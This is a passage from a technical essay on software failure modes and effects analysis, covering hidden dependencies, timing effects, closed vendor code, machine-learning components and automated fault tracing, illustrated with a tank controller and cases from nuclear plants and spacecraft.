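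Betancourt and colleagues point out that a real system can have hundreds of units, each with hundreds of lines of code, exchanging hundreds of data fields. If each unit passed its results to three others, a wrong value could take 243 routes in five steps. They consider analyzing such a system "quite challenging even with the use of tools".

Some failures also make a program run in an order its designers didn't plan. When a program divides by zero, the processor typically leaves the normal sequence and jumps to an error-handling routine. Suppose that line 5 of the tank program averaged only the valid readings, dividing their sum by how many there were. If all ten were invalid, the division would fail, and lines 6 to 12 might not run on that pass. An analyst who looked only at the lines that read `level` would miss that line 12 had stopped sending commands.

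### Dependencies that no diagram shows

Two modules can interfere with each other, usually through memory, even if neither calls the other and no data passes between them. A module that writes past the end of its own memory can change a value that belongs to another module, as a bad `i` could in the tank program. A pointer is a variable that holds a memory address, and a wrong one can send the write almost anywhere. Betancourt and colleagues warn that the second module might not use the corrupted value until six months later.

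The loss of Mars Global Surveyor, a NASA spacecraft, followed nearly that pattern. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) explains that a routine command loaded data at the wrong memory address and corrupted the parameters that controlled the spacecraft's positioning. The corrupted parameters did no harm for five months, until the spacecraft used them and turned to an angle at which a battery overheated. The spacecraft then ran out of power. An engineer tracing the effects of a memory command would have little reason to look at the battery.

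Modules also share hardware. Two unrelated modules may use the same bus, the set of connections that carries data between the processor, memory and other devices. If one module leaves the bus in a faulty state, the other may stop working. Modules share the processor's time too, so one that runs for too long can delay everything else.

Betancourt and colleagues describe an accident at the Bruce-4 reactor in Canada in January 1990 that involved this kind of interference. To deal with a minor fault elsewhere in the plant, the control computer interrupted the routine that positioned the refuelling machine. The fault and the machine were connected only through the computer. Because of a programming mistake, the computer stored the wrong return address and resumed the routine in the wrong place. The machine, which was locked onto one of the reactor's fuel channels, released its brake and dropped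 its refuelling assembly about 0.9 metres, causing a small loss of coolant.

Hidden dependencies can also be assumptions. Two components may each be correct by themselves but rely on different assumptions about the rest of the system, and programmers often don't write them down.

Betancourt and colleagues conclude that FMEA of the documented design will not reveal such paths. This is a strong argument against relying on diagrams, but it applies less to reading the code. A reader can see that line 2 of the tank program uses `i` without checking it, even if the code does not show what a bad `i` would overwrite.

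### Masking and latent failures

Sometimes one part of a program hides the failure of another. This masking is often deliberate and useful, but it makes "no effect" a risky entry in a worksheet, because the entry is true only while the masking part works and has the right information.

Masking can also remove a warning that the operators need. At the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona, a protection computer was required to trip a channel if two redundant input cards in that channel failed. Somebody mistranslated this requirement during an update, and the new software instead kept using the last good value it had stored, which could have hidden a real need to shut down. The problem was discovered in May 2005. According to Betancourt and colleagues, the defect was common to all the channels.

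A latent failure has already happened but has not yet produced a symptom. Suppose the tank's programmers have removed line 9, so that the two protections no longer share `level`, and sensor B then sticks at 50. The pump normally keeps the liquid between 40 and 60 per cent, so the valve function doesn't need to act and nobody notices the fault. The weekly valve test doesn't reveal it, because the test checks only that the valve moves. If sensor A sticks months later while the pump is running, the tank overflows.

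This combination is more likely than it may seem, because a latent failure can go undetected for years and the second failure only has to happen once in that time. At Buncefield, the switch had a latent failure, and the second failure happened often. The JRC notes that the gauge's float stuck so repeatedly that staff used alarm clocks to time the filling of tanks.

The first main disadvantage of SFMEA that ECSS lists is that the analysis does not consider multiple failures. The military standard's exception for undetectable failures covers sensor B only if the analyst realises that nothing would reveal the fault.

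### One mistake, several wrong variables

Several variables can also go wrong together because of a single mistake, which was Hecht's objection to analysing one output variable at a time.

The repaired tank program, without line 9, could easily contain such an error. Both sensors send a voltage, and the programmer naturally writes one routine to convert voltages into percentages. If that routine has the wrong scale and returns half the true level, both sensors appear to read low. The worksheet, however, treats them separately:

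| Wrong variable | Pump | Valve | System effect | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `level` is half the true value | Runs until the valve closes | Closes above 90% | Production stops | III |
| `level_b` is half the true value | Stops above 60% | Would not close in an emergency | None while the pump function works | IV |
| Both are half the true value | Never stops | Never closes | Tank overflows | I |

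An ordinary single-failure worksheet would include only the first two rows. An analyst who applied the exception for protective functions would correctly raise the second row to I, but the worksheet would still not show that one mistake can cause both failures.

The omission comes from an assumption that makes detailed analysis practical. As Betancourt and colleagues observe, the analyst in an FMEA assumes that every variable may fail, whatever the cause. The analyst therefore does not have to list every mistake a programmer could make, but the row for `level` does not show what else the same mistake would have corrupted.

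### The cost of checking pairs

The obvious answer is to analyse variables two at a time. The program with 200 variables, which needed 1,000 rows for single failures, has

200 × 199 ÷ 2 = 19,900 pairs.

If each of 200 variables has five failure modes, every pair of variables has 25 combinations, for a total of 497,500 cases. At 15 minutes per case, one person would need about 62 years of full-time work to analyze them. Sets of three variables would add more than 164 million cases.

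The pairs include the conversion mistake, but also a very large number of combinations that have no common cause or no effect on anything important. Half a million is therefore an upper limit on the cases worth analyzing. To defend detailed SFMEA, an engineer has to show that analysts can safely discard most of them.

### Making the problem smaller

One way is to draw a dependency graph, which has an arrow from each variable to every other variable that it influences. For the tank program, the main arrows are:

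```
i → reading
sensor A → reading → total → level → pump
sensor B → level_b → valve → pump
level → level_b     (line 9)
```

The last arrow shows that `level` can affect both protections. Anything that affects both needs attention first, because it may defeat them by itself.

With line 9 removed, an overflow requires a failure on both the pump's side and the valve's. Five variables (`i`, `reading`, `total`, `level` and `pump`) are on the pump's side and two (`level_b` and `valve`) are on the valve's, so only 10 of the 21 possible pairs can cause an overflow. The saving grows with the size of the program. If 15 of the 200 variables fed one protection and 10 others fed the second, the analyst would have to check 150 pairs for that hazard, or 3,750 cases. At 15 minutes per case, this would take about six months instead of 62 years.

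The graph has to include routines as well as variables, or the analyst will miss the conversion mistake. It also has to be complete, because one stray write can create a dependency that the graph doesn't show, and the analyst will then have discarded pairs that matter.

Memory partitioning can prevent stray writes between components. The processor gives each part of the program its own area of memory and blocks writes outside it. A separation kernel, a small control program that runs beneath the others, can also guarantee each part a share of processor time. If the pump and valve functions were in separate partitions, a bad `i` could still damage the pump's data but not change `valve`.

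ECSS calls this a promising solution, particularly with control software that follows ARINC 653, an aviation standard for partitioning. But the kernel then needs the same level of care as the most critical software it supports. ECSS also warned in 2017 that the processors and operating systems typical of European spacecraft could not stop one component from corrupting another's memory or taking too much processor time. On such a computer, a short list of pairs depends on the assumption that components don't interfere with each other in these ways, which the system does not enforce.

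Partitions do not stop wrong values that travel by permitted routes. ECSS notes that these spread silently unless the software checks for them. A partition boundary would not have made line 9 safe, because the program was supposed to pass `level` to the valve function. It also would not help if both partitions used the same faulty conversion routine.

Range checks catch some of these values. If the program rejects any `i` outside 0 to 9, line 2 can no longer write past the end of the list, and the analyst can delete that path from the graph. But a check for values between 0 and 100 will accept a `level` that is stuck at 50. Catching that requires a plausibility check, which compares the value with other information available to the program. At Buncefield, petrol was entering the tank at 550 cubic metres an hour, so nearly 1,300 cubic metres would have flowed in between 3 and 5.20 a.m. while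 the gauge showed no change.

A check can also create a new dependency, as line 9 did. ECSS adds that a check is of little use unless engineers have decided what the software should do when a value fails it. In the tank, it would be safer to stop the pump and sound an alarm when the sensors disagree, since neither action depends on knowing which sensor is right. Comparing the sensors would still miss a fault in the conversion routine that halved both readings, because the two would agree. A check on the rate of filling would catch that fault, because `level` would rise by five points a minute instead of ten.

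## Effects that depend on timing

A check on the rate of filling works because it compares `level` with a clock. A worksheet row doesn't include timing, only one failure mode paired with one system effect and one severity. That suits a failure whose effect is the same whenever it happens and however long it lasts, but the effects of many failures in control software vary with timing and duration. Chen and colleagues mention time dependence only among the minor problems of SFMEA, but in the tank, timing can determine whether a failure goes unnoticed or kills someone.

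### How long a reading stays frozen

In the one-sensor design, the pump and valve functions both read `level`. Suppose the factory has replaced the pump with one three times as powerful, without changing the software. The liquid now rises by 30 percentage points a minute (0.5 a second) instead of ten.

The pump is running and the liquid has just reached 60 per cent when `level` freezes at 60. The program stops the pump only above 60, so the pump runs on. If the freeze lasts *d* seconds, the true level at the end of it is

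60 + 0.5 × *d* per cent.

| Freeze lasts | True level when it ends | What happens | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 61% | Pump stops one point late | IV |
| 30 seconds | 75% | Pump stops 15 points late | IV |
| 70 seconds | 95% | Pump stops and valve closes; production stops unless an operator resets the valve | III |
| 80 seconds or more | 100% | Tank overflows | I |

Under the military procedure, the analyst would rate the failure by its worst potential consequence and enter category I. That severity is correct, but the designer can't tell from it how quickly a remedy has to work. A check that rejects a frozen value after five seconds would protect the tank and one that waits two minutes would not, yet both would fit an entry such as "detect frozen `level`".

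With the old pump, the same freeze would have taken four minutes to cause an overflow. A row in the FMEA can therefore become out of date when the maintenance department replaces a pump, even if the code hasn't changed.

### When a failure happens, and in what order

The same freeze has different effects at different points in the filling cycle. If the pump is off, two seconds of frozen readings have no effect. A longer freeze could let the tank run dry, but could not make it overflow. Even with the pump running, a freeze that begins at 45 per cent makes no difference for the first 30 seconds, because the pump would have kept running until 60 per cent.

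The effect of two failures can depend on the order in which they happen. The Brookhaven team found this when it simulated the feedwater controller it had earlier analysed by hand, in work reported in the NRC's *Modeling a Digital Feedwater Control System Using Traditional Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods* (2009). Suppose that one of the main processor's two readings of feedwater flow goes impossibly high, and that the backup processor's converter for sensor readings also fails. The plant can survive either failure alone. If the flow reading fails first, the main processor hands control to the backup, and the plant loses automatic control when the backup's converter fails. If the converter fails first, the main processor detects that the backup is unavailable, so when the flow reading fails it stays in control and uses its other one.

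The team found 510 such pairs. An analyst who had listed them without specifying an order would have had no single effect to enter for any of them.

Data can also go stale, meaning that a value was right when the sensor measured it but is wrong by the time the program uses it. Some staleness is normal and harmless. The tank's `level` is an average of ten readings, the oldest of them 0.9 seconds old, so it lags about 0.2 points behind the liquid while the new pump runs. If the sampling code stopped for 20 seconds, `level` would be ten points behind, and the program could detect this only if something else, such as a time stamp, came with the value.

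In the feedwater processors, one routine reads the sensors every 50 milliseconds, while the control program runs every 110 milliseconds on a separate timer. A reading can therefore be up to 50 milliseconds old when the control program picks it up, and its age changes from one pass to the next. An analyst who assumed the program always works with current data would be slightly wrong on almost every pass.

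### A standby that takes over too soon

Two safeguards can interfere with each other even when each works as designed. Suppose the command from the main processor to the main valve's controller fails to zero, and the controller passes the zero to the valve. According to the plant's information, the main processor should detect the discrepancy and hand over to the backup processor, whose commands reach the controller through a separate input. Automatic control would then continue.

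The main processor waits one second before it hands over to the backup processor, but the standby controller checks the same output at least once every 100 milliseconds. As the NRC points out, the standby controller will take over first and prevent the handover. It then works as a manual control station, so the plant loses automatic control even though the backup processor is healthy.

The obvious repairs have drawbacks. The handover logic includes delays because both processors use the same sensors. If both reacted at once to a bad reading, both could declare themselves failed and leave the operators in manual control. Slowing down the standby instead would leave the valve with a zero command for more than a second, and the valve closes when it loses its signal. The plant's engineers set the watchdog's time limit after judging that the system would stay stable for up to 750 milliseconds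 without a fresh signal from the processor. Whether it would stay stable for longer than that with the valve closing depends on how the water and steam behave.

Comparing two delays was enough to find the race, without any simulation. The delays are easy to miss because they belong to different modules, which usually have separate worksheets. A sensible precaution is to write a reaction time beside every compensating provision. A reviewer who saw "standby takes over, 0.1 seconds" and "backup processor takes over, 1 second" listed for the same failure would at least ask which one the designers wanted.

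### A network with no longest delay

On the network that links the feedwater system's four device controllers, a late output might never arrive, though an analyst who enters "output late" usually assumes that it will. Each device checks the network before it sends, and waits if another is transmitting. If two start at nearly the same moment, their messages collide. Neither device detects the collision until no reply has come within a set time, and then each sends its message again.

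These rules work well enough while every device functions correctly, but the NRC warns that a single faulty device could delay communication indefinitely, so the controllers would lose contact permanently. One remedy is to count each device's failed transmissions and disconnect it after a certain number.

In this plant the consequences would be modest, because the network carries mainly alarm information and clock settings, and commands to the valves and pump have their own connections. The standby controller also contacts the other three every second and raises an alarm if it gets no answer. If the same network carried the valve commands, the analyst would have no maximum delay to compare with the time available, so the only safe entry would be that the command never arrives.

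### Why a worksheet cannot follow a transient

A transient is the period in which a system moves from one steady condition to another. Because the feedwater controller keeps responding to the water level, the effect of a failure during a transient depends on the level at that moment and whether it is rising or falling. The NRC states that FMEA cannot evaluate these responses without considering the controlled process, meaning the water, steam and pipework that the controller acts on.

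The difficulty appears in the team's worksheets. One row covers a sudden small change in the speed command to the feedwater pump. The processors compare the command with what the pump's controller sends back, but they don't detect a change below a set threshold, which could disturb the flow. The team sensibly advised setting the threshold at a change the control system can compensate for without a plant trip, but the row does not give the size of that change because it depends on how the steam generator responds. Another row covers a fluctuating command, which the operators may or may not notice, depending on how fast and severe the fluctuations are.

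Simulating the controller solves only part of this problem. The Brookhaven simulation ran the control software with its delays but had no model of the steam generator, so the sensor readings stayed fixed unless a failure changed them. The NRC acknowledges that the tool could not be used to evaluate a second failure that occurred during the transient caused by the first. The team expected this to matter little because transients are very short compared with a year of operation, so independent failures would rarely occur so close together.

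That is reasonable for worn-out components but less convincing for software, because a handover can itself trigger the next failure. The backup processor runs the controlling part of the program only after it has taken over, so a fault in that part could first show up during a transient.

The team also had trouble with slow drift. They assumed that any drifting signal would eventually leave its permitted range, which is too pessimistic for a small drift that the controller can absorb and too optimistic for a water-level reading that drifts but stays within range. The processor rejects an impossible reading and uses the other sensor, but it may accept a plausible reading that is wrong. The team was not sure that adding a model of the plant would be worth the effort.

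### Adding rows for each situation

The simplest remedy is to give a failure mode a separate row for each situation in which its effect differs. The frozen `level` would have one row for "pump running" and another for "pump off".

Struss's *Model-based Analysis of Embedded Systems* offers some support for this approach. It describes an automated FMEA of a truck's engine, clutch, gearbox and brakes, and each row in its example tables combines a fault with a driving situation. For instance, a mistaken command to close the clutch is dangerous when the engine is running and the truck is stopped in front of a pedestrian crossing, because the truck may move forward. Struss argues that software faults matter only through what they make the physical system do. He also observes that hazards commonly result from a fault in one state of the physical system, not from a sequence of states. If so, a list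 of situations would cover most hazards without any model of timing.

The argument applies better to a truck than to a tank of liquid. A wrongly closed clutch pushes the truck forward almost at once, but a frozen reading becomes dangerous only once enough liquid has accumulated. Systems that store something, such as water, heat or electric charge, often have this delay. For these systems, the analyst needs to know the starting level and the length of the freeze, as well as whether the pump is running.

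Each extra row takes little work, but the total adds up. Considering the twelve-line tank program with the pump both on and off would increase its rows from 28 to 56. The larger program, with 200 variables, already needed 4,000 judgements for four operating modes. Separating brief, long and permanent failures would raise that to 12,000, which would take one person about 18 months at 15 minutes per judgement.

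Changes between modes also need rows, and four modes allow twelve changes. One top-level failure mode in the Brookhaven team's analysis was failing to switch to low-power control as reactor power fell. The steam generators could then receive too much water, which could trip the reactor.

### Time to hazard

An easier remedy is to add to the row the time from the start of the failure to the accident if nothing intervenes. NASA requires safety-critical software to respond to an abnormal condition "within the time needed to prevent a hazardous event", and an engineer can't check that requirement without this figure. The military worksheet has no column for it, but it can go under remarks.

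For the tank, the worst moment for `level` to freeze in normal running is just as the liquid reaches 60 per cent. The functional analysis proposed an alarm if the pump has run for a minute and `level` has not changed. The time to hazard shows what the new pump has done to that protection:

| | Old pump | New pump |
|---|---|---|
| Time to hazard | 240 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Alarm sounds after | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
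| Time left for the operator | 180 seconds | 20 seconds |

Someone may be able to read the alarm, work out what it means and stop the pump in three minutes, but probably not in twenty seconds. The program should stop the pump itself, and it need not wait a minute to detect the problem, because `level` ought to rise by five points in ten seconds.

For the tank, the analyst can calculate this entry with one division. For a steam generator, engineers need test results, a model or a judgement they are prepared to defend, as with the 750-millisecond limit on the watchdog. The row should also list the starting conditions the analyst chose, because the number applies only to them. Even so, this remedy offers the most benefit for the effort of those available, because a rough figure is often enough to show that a safeguard is too slow.

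### Simulation and timed models

When the outcome depends on feedback and the order of events, engineers can run the control software in a simulation or build a model that includes time explicitly. The number of cases to simulate grows quickly with the length of the failure sequence. The Brookhaven team's tool generated 421 single failures, 128,779 ordered sequences of two, and nearly 37 million of three.

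In 2007, the NRC's *Dynamic Reliability Modeling of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* tried two kinds of timed model on a feedwater controller. A Markov model divides the system's possible conditions into states and gives the probability of moving from one state to another in each time step. The dynamic flowgraph methodology uses a diagram of causes and effects, in which each variable has a few possible values and some effects take one or more time steps to appear. An analyst can trace the diagram forward from a failure or backward from an accident.

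The tank shows what such a model can add. Divide time into steps of ten seconds, and suppose that a frozen `level` has an even chance of recovering in each step. With the new pump, the freeze must survive eight steps to cause an overflow, so the probability is

0.5⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4 per cent.

With the old pump, the freeze would have to last 24 steps to cause an overflow, and the probability of that would be about one in 17 million. Tripling the pump's power would therefore have made an overflow some 65,000 times more likely, which no worksheet would show. But this result depends completely on the even chance of recovery, which is an invented figure. If the freeze came from a halted task that never recovers, the tank would overflow every time with either pump.

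The NRC had the same problem on a larger scale, and said the hardest challenge to resolve was whether the failure data were acceptable. It thought the models could still help identify dangerous sequences without good data. The models also need a description of the physical process, here a model of the steam generator that treated different conditions of its water and steam separately. The work was a proof of concept, and the NRC wanted more evidence that the methods would be practical for other systems. In a follow-up, the NRC (2009) applied both methods to the same benchmark controller.

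## Code the analyst cannot read

Chen and colleagues' other main objection to SFMEA concerns code that a vendor keeps secret. Until now, the analyst could read every line of the tank controller's program. Suppose instead that a sensor company supplies lines 1 to 5, which calculate the average, as a sealed module. The data sheet specifies only that the module reads sensor A and returns `level`, from 0 to 100, ten times a second.

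Of the 28 rows in the detailed worksheet, 11 disappear, because they covered `reading`, `total`, `i` and the averaging algorithm. The three rows for `level` survive, and the analyst can still trace a wrong value from there to the pump and valve. But the rows have lost much of their content:

- **Variables.** Nobody outside the company knows that `total` exists. The row "`level` too low" gives no hint that a momentary disturbance could make the error permanent.
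- **Uses.** A bad `i` could make the module write past the end of its list. An analyst who sees one input and one output has no reason to suspect an effect on `valve`.
- **Error handling.** If sensor A's wire breaks, the module might return 0, which would start the pump and keep it running. Or it might repeat the last good value, which would leave the pump as it was.

A list of inputs can expose a dependency even when the analyst cannot read the code. If the vendor had supplied the valve function instead, line 9 and the worst fault in the program would be hidden. But the data sheet would have to list `level` among the module's inputs, and an analyst could ask why an independent protection needs it.

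### The serial port

The Brookhaven team encountered this problem in the feedwater controller. The main processor exchanges data with a display panel through a serial port, a connection that carries one bit at a time. The control program operates the port by calling routines in Windows. The NRC reports that it was difficult to draw conclusions about the port's failure modes without knowing both pieces of software.

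Suppose the port stops accepting data. The Windows routine might report an error at once, and the control program might ignore it, so only the display would be affected. Or the routine might wait for the port to recover while the control program waits for the routine, leaving nothing to control the feedwater until the watchdog trips. An analyst who had read only the control program would know how it handles an error, but not whether Windows ever reports one.

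The team also had less information about the device controllers than about the processors, and expected its detailed analyses of the two to differ in completeness. A finished worksheet does not show such differences, because a row based on code looks the same as one based on a brochure. A column giving the basis for each entry (code, document, test or assumption) would help.

### Seven assumptions about a reactor's display

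Chen and colleagues ran short of documents in their own case study. They analysed a system in the APR1400, a Korean reactor design, that warns operators when the core is losing adequate cooling. The exact diagram is proprietary, so they pieced one together from published sources and stated seven assumptions:

| Missing information | Assumption | Effect on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| How the alarms work inside | Each compares a value with one limit, which an operator sets by hand | Adds possible software failures |
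| The exact architecture | The pieced-together diagram is close enough | Some failures may not exist in the real system, and others may be missing |
| How the system handles individual sensors | If one sensor fails, the whole array fails | Removes partial failures |
| How the system connects to the safety network | Directly, without a central server | Removes a layer of communication that could fail |
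| The hardware schematic | Ignore mistakes in the hardware design | Removes those failures |
| Whether the two redundant divisions differ in design | They are identical | Exposes both to the same design fault |
| How operators respond to wrong information | It always leads them to a wrong decision | Overstates the effect of some failures |

Only the last has nothing to do with missing documents. Predicting what operators would do needs a separate study of human reliability.

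The assumption that one failure causes the loss of more than 90 temperature sensors may leave out a failure that is harder to notice, even though it looks pessimistic. Suppose the system averages the 61 sensors at the core's exit. If one of them reads 305 degrees too low, the average drops by five degrees, and the operator sees a plausible, slightly reassuring number. If the system shows the highest reading instead, the same fault has no effect, but a sensor that reads too high could prompt a needless shutdown. Chen and colleagues chose the simpler assumption to avoid "unsupported speculation" about which method the system uses.

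Because some assumptions add failures and others remove them, a reader can't tell whether the result overstates or understates failures. Chen and colleagues accept this and offer their results only as a demonstration of the method.

That method combined fault trees with STPA and did not use SFMEA, yet it still needed the assumptions. Secrecy is therefore a poor reason to prefer another method to SFMEA in general. It does rule out analysis at the detailed level, where the analyst needs the variables. With any method, analyzing what passes between components takes less information, provided somebody has documented the interfaces.

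### Ways to get evidence

The most complete remedy is a contract that lets the buyer's analysts read the code, perhaps at the vendor's offices and under a confidentiality agreement. The buyer should ask for this before the purchase, while the vendor still wants the sale. The analysts can then gather the same evidence as they would from the buyer's own code, with the same amount of work.

Without access to a module's code, the analyst can work at its interface and suppose that each output is missing, wrong, late or stuck. This shows whether the rest of the system would tolerate these failures, but not how the module is likely to fail. The method assumes that the module affects the rest of the system only through its listed outputs, so the results are much more convincing if the processor confines the module to its own area of memory.

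Engineers can fill some of the gaps with fault injection, which means causing failures on purpose. Disconnecting sensor A would show within a minute whether the sealed module returns 0 or repeats its last value. Blocking the serial port on a spare feedwater controller would show whether the control program carries on. Such a test replaces an assumption with an observation, but only under the conditions tested. The port might behave differently if it failed halfway through a message.

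A wrapper is a layer of the buyer's own code that checks a module's outputs before anything else uses them. For the tank, it could apply the range and plausibility checks described earlier to `level`. The buyer can read the wrapper, so the analyst can again analyze the code that matters most in detail. However, the wrapper can miss the same wrong values as any range or plausibility check, and a stray write to memory bypasses it.

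Finally, the vendor may supply its own FMEA. The people who wrote it could see the code but probably knew nothing about the tank. They might reasonably call it safe to repeat the last good value if the sensor fails, but doing so can make this tank overflow. The buyer should treat the effects listed by the vendor as failure modes in its own worksheet, as in any analysis that moves up a level.

### Rules for nuclear plants and medical devices

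American nuclear plants can use commercial products for safety functions after a process called dedication, in which the buyer establishes reasonable assurance that the product will perform them. The NRC's *Dedication of Commercial-Grade Digital Instrumentation and Control Items* (2022) describes this process for digital equipment. The buyer has to verify the product's dependability as well as its physical features and performance, because tests and inspections alone reveal too little about software.

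Under 1996 guidance that the NRC still accepts, the buyer surveys how the vendor works, checks the product's operating record, and has specialists review its development, its logic and its response to faults. The buyer decides how deep to go based on the product's complexity and its importance to safety. The NRC acknowledges that this takes a lot of judgement and that reviewers can reach different results. The guidance also stresses functions that the plant doesn't want. For example, a commercial controller may have a self-tuning mode that the plant will never use, and an analyst who lists only the useful functions will leave it out.

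The NRC issued the guide in November 2022 to add an easier way to verify dependability. The buyer can rely on a certificate that the product meets IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety equipment. An accredited certifier examines the design and the vendor's procedures, does its own analysis of failure modes, effects and diagnostics, and studies failures in the field. The certificate replaces the buyer's survey of the vendor, but the buyer must still check the certifier periodically and follow the conditions in the product's safety manual.

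Unlike an interface analysis, a certificate gives the buyer the judgement of someone who has examined the design. But the certifier's failure analysis is mainly for producing failure rates, which are more meaningful for hardware than for software. The certifier also doesn't know what the plant will connect to the product, so the buyer still has to work out how its failures would affect the system.

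Makers of medical devices call such a component SOUP, for "software of unknown provenance". Under IEC 62304, the international standard for medical software, the term covers off-the-shelf software not written for a medical device, and older software without adequate development records. As amended in 2015, the standard requires two things of manufacturers for all but the lowest safety class. They must specify what they need the component to do and, if its failure could contribute to a hazard, check the supplier's published list of known bugs, though this list includes only faults that somebody has already found.

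The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, recommends a detailed software FMEA only when nothing outside the software can control the risk from an error or when the product contains SOUP. The institute means an analysis of components, so it can cover SOUP even though analysts often can't examine that code in detail. Developers trace each error through a precise model of the architecture to the software's external interfaces, and colleagues with medical knowledge then work out the harm to patients. The institute warns that dividing the software too finely makes the file so long that people are more likely to overlook the real risks.

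### Trained models

Machine-learning models are hard to analyze even when the developer publishes them. A neural network calculates its output from millions or billions of numbers, called parameters, which a training program adjusts until the network performs well on examples. An analyst can read every parameter of a published network, but a single parameter has no meaning of its own, so nobody can work out the effect of "parameter 4,182,007 is too high" by reading. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems using Machine Learning*, a Siemens presentation by Zeller, adds that such systems are hard to divide into functional blocks that people can understand.

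When analysts cannot read the code, they can run experiments instead. *TreeFI* (2026) groups a network's values by how much a flipped bit would change them, injects faults into a sample from each group, and estimates a failure rate. *RAPID-DNN* (2026) found that each network had only a few layers where faults greatly reduced accuracy, and that the location of these layers varied between networks. Engineers can use such results to decide what to protect from hardware faults. The results are little help when a model has learned the wrong thing, because no hardware fault has changed its parameters.

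Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that FMEA is altogether unsuitable for these models, because it assumes parts with known functions that fail at random, whereas a model's failures are systematic and can emerge from the system as a whole. This is a strong argument against treating parameters as the parts, but an analyst can choose other parts.

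One option is to analyze the steps engineers follow to make the model. *Introducing The ML FMEA* (Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into eleven steps, from requesting data to studying feedback after release. In one failure mode, data collection takes so long that the season changes and the model learns from outdated conditions. A follow-up, *The ML FMEA in Action* (Schmitt, Shinde and colleagues, 2026), added a step for defining the problem and its hazards, and another for constructing the correct answers or rewards used in training. This analysis should catch careless development, but an analyst can't predict what a vehicle will do in snow from a row such as "too little data from winter".

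Analysts can instead examine the model's output, as the best study of 2025 and 2026 does. *Evaluating Patient Safety Risks in Generative AI* (Bednarczyk, Zaghir and colleagues, 2026) examined hospital discharge summaries written by a language model. Eight experts from several disciplines drew up a final list of 14 failure modes and five-point scales for occurrence, severity and detectability. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model, wrote 36 summaries from the real records of four patients in Geneva. Reviewers then independently marked the failures in two rounds.

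The reviewers' agreement improved between the rounds. By the end it was moderate to substantial on which failure modes were present, and good on severity and detectability. They scored the method's usability at 79.2 out of 100. These results are encouraging because two competent analysts using this technique often produce different worksheets, but reviewers can agree and still miss the same error. The sample is also small. A failure that occurs in one summary in a hundred has about a 70 per cent chance of not appearing in 36 independent summaries, and several summaries of the same patient are not independent.

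More summaries would fix that. Because the model already exists, engineers can run it thousands of times and count how often each failure occurs, whereas in ordinary SFMEA they have to guess an occurrence score. They still need judgement to decide which failure modes to list. *Development and Clinical Evaluation of a Large Language Model–Based System* describes a similar test of heart-scan reports written for patients, for which the researchers listed only three failure modes beforehand: invented clinical implications, omitted changes over time, and misread numbers.

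In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) applied FMEA's severity ratings to a running system. They put errors into financial documents and had an AI auditing system process them in 220 runs. Fixed rules sent 243 serious findings to people and left 10,210 minor ones to automatic tracking, which saves a great deal of reading. But the planted errors made no detectable difference to the results, because faulty connections between the system's stages masked them. Faults injected into a closed component could be masked in the same way, so it helps to make sure first that the system around it works.

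When a company rents a model over the internet, the analyst may be unable to read even the parameters, and the supplier can change the interface. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) lists such changes as a failure mode. The analyst then needs to repeat an FMEA of the output after every update, and the system around the model needs checks that don't depend on which version is running. *Planning for Mistakes* (Kaestner and Vasilescu, 2025), a university lecture on machine learning in production, teaches engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component.

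## Automating the analysis

Most of the work in a detailed worksheet is mechanical. The analyst follows a wrong value from line to line, and a computer can do that thousands of times without skipping a line. Carmakers were routinely using such programs for electrical faults by 2011, but automating the analysis of software took longer. *Model-Based Failure Modes and Effects Analysis of Software*, an early paper from Aberystwyth University in Wales, noted that several people had described doing SFMEA by hand but nobody had tried to automate it.

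### Tracing faults through a graph of the code

Neal Snooke and Chris Price, both at Aberystwyth, built a tool that reads source code and traces faults without running the program. They presented it in *An Automated Software FMEA* (2008) and extended the idea in *Model-driven automated software FMEA* (2011). The tool works in three steps:

1. **Build a graph.** Each variable becomes a point, and each statement becomes an arrow from the values it uses to the value it changes. If the program writes to a variable twice, each value gets its own point, so that the tool doesn't confuse the old value with the new one.
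2. **Inject a fault.** The tool assumes that one value is wrong, whatever the cause, and follows the arrows to everything that depends on it. At branches and loops it assumes the worst.
3. **Report the effect on the program's purpose.** A list of every affected variable would swamp an engineer. Somebody therefore writes down what the program is for, what triggers each function and what should result, and links these to variables. The tool then reports which functions the fault could spoil.

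One of their examples is a program that pays travel expenses. Its function "print cheque" succeeds only if the program prints the amount in figures, the amount in words and the other details. If a wrong value reaches any of these, the engineer sees the effect described as a failure to transfer money rather than as a list of variables.

For the twelve-line tank program, a tool like this would draw the dependency graph automatically and should find line 9 almost at once. The graph also has a loop from `total` back to itself, which suggests that a momentary error there could persist.

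This is the best answer so far to the problem of interdependent variables. The tool can treat any statement as faulty, including one in a shared routine, so a mistake in converting voltages to percentages would show up in both sensors' values. It also makes pairs of faults manageable. Because the tool ignores the size of an error and assumes that nothing masks it, the effects of two faults together are just their two lists combined. A program with 200 variables therefore needs 200 traces, compared with nearly half a million cases by hand, and a computer can search the lists for pairs that defeat both protections.

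Automated analysis can raise false alarms. *Lessons from Engineering* (Snooke, 2010) contrasts testing, which is precise but covers few cases, with an analysis that covers many cases but might only label each output good, definitely faulty or possibly faulty. Those labels don't distinguish a `level` that is 15 points too low from one that is 45 points too low, although only the second makes the tank overflow.

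Suppose the programmers replace line 9 with a rule that the valve function uses the higher of the two readings. If `level` sticks at 50, the function now uses sensor B's correct reading of 95 and closes the valve. But the graph still has an arrow from `level` to `valve`, so the tool would still warn that the valve function might fail to prevent an overflow.

Snooke and Price accept that their tool will sometimes report effects that an engineer knows are impossible, but they don't say how often. This is a serious gap, because dismissing false alarms could take up much of the time saved on tracing. They suggest using test results to rule out many of the suspected faults. Snooke also sensibly suggests that an engineer who knows why a failure can't happen should write down the reason and add a check to the code to enforce it.

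The tool handles much of the Java language, and its developers have used it on a payroll program of a few thousand lines. They expect the method to suit C programs that follow MISRA C, a set of coding rules for safety-critical embedded software. It can't handle assembly language or arithmetic on memory addresses, because a wrong address could spread a fault to any part of the program. In 2011 it also lacked support for recursion, in which a routine calls itself, and for some data structures that the program creates as it runs. A payroll program is also easier to analyze than a reactor controller, because no physical process feeds back into it.

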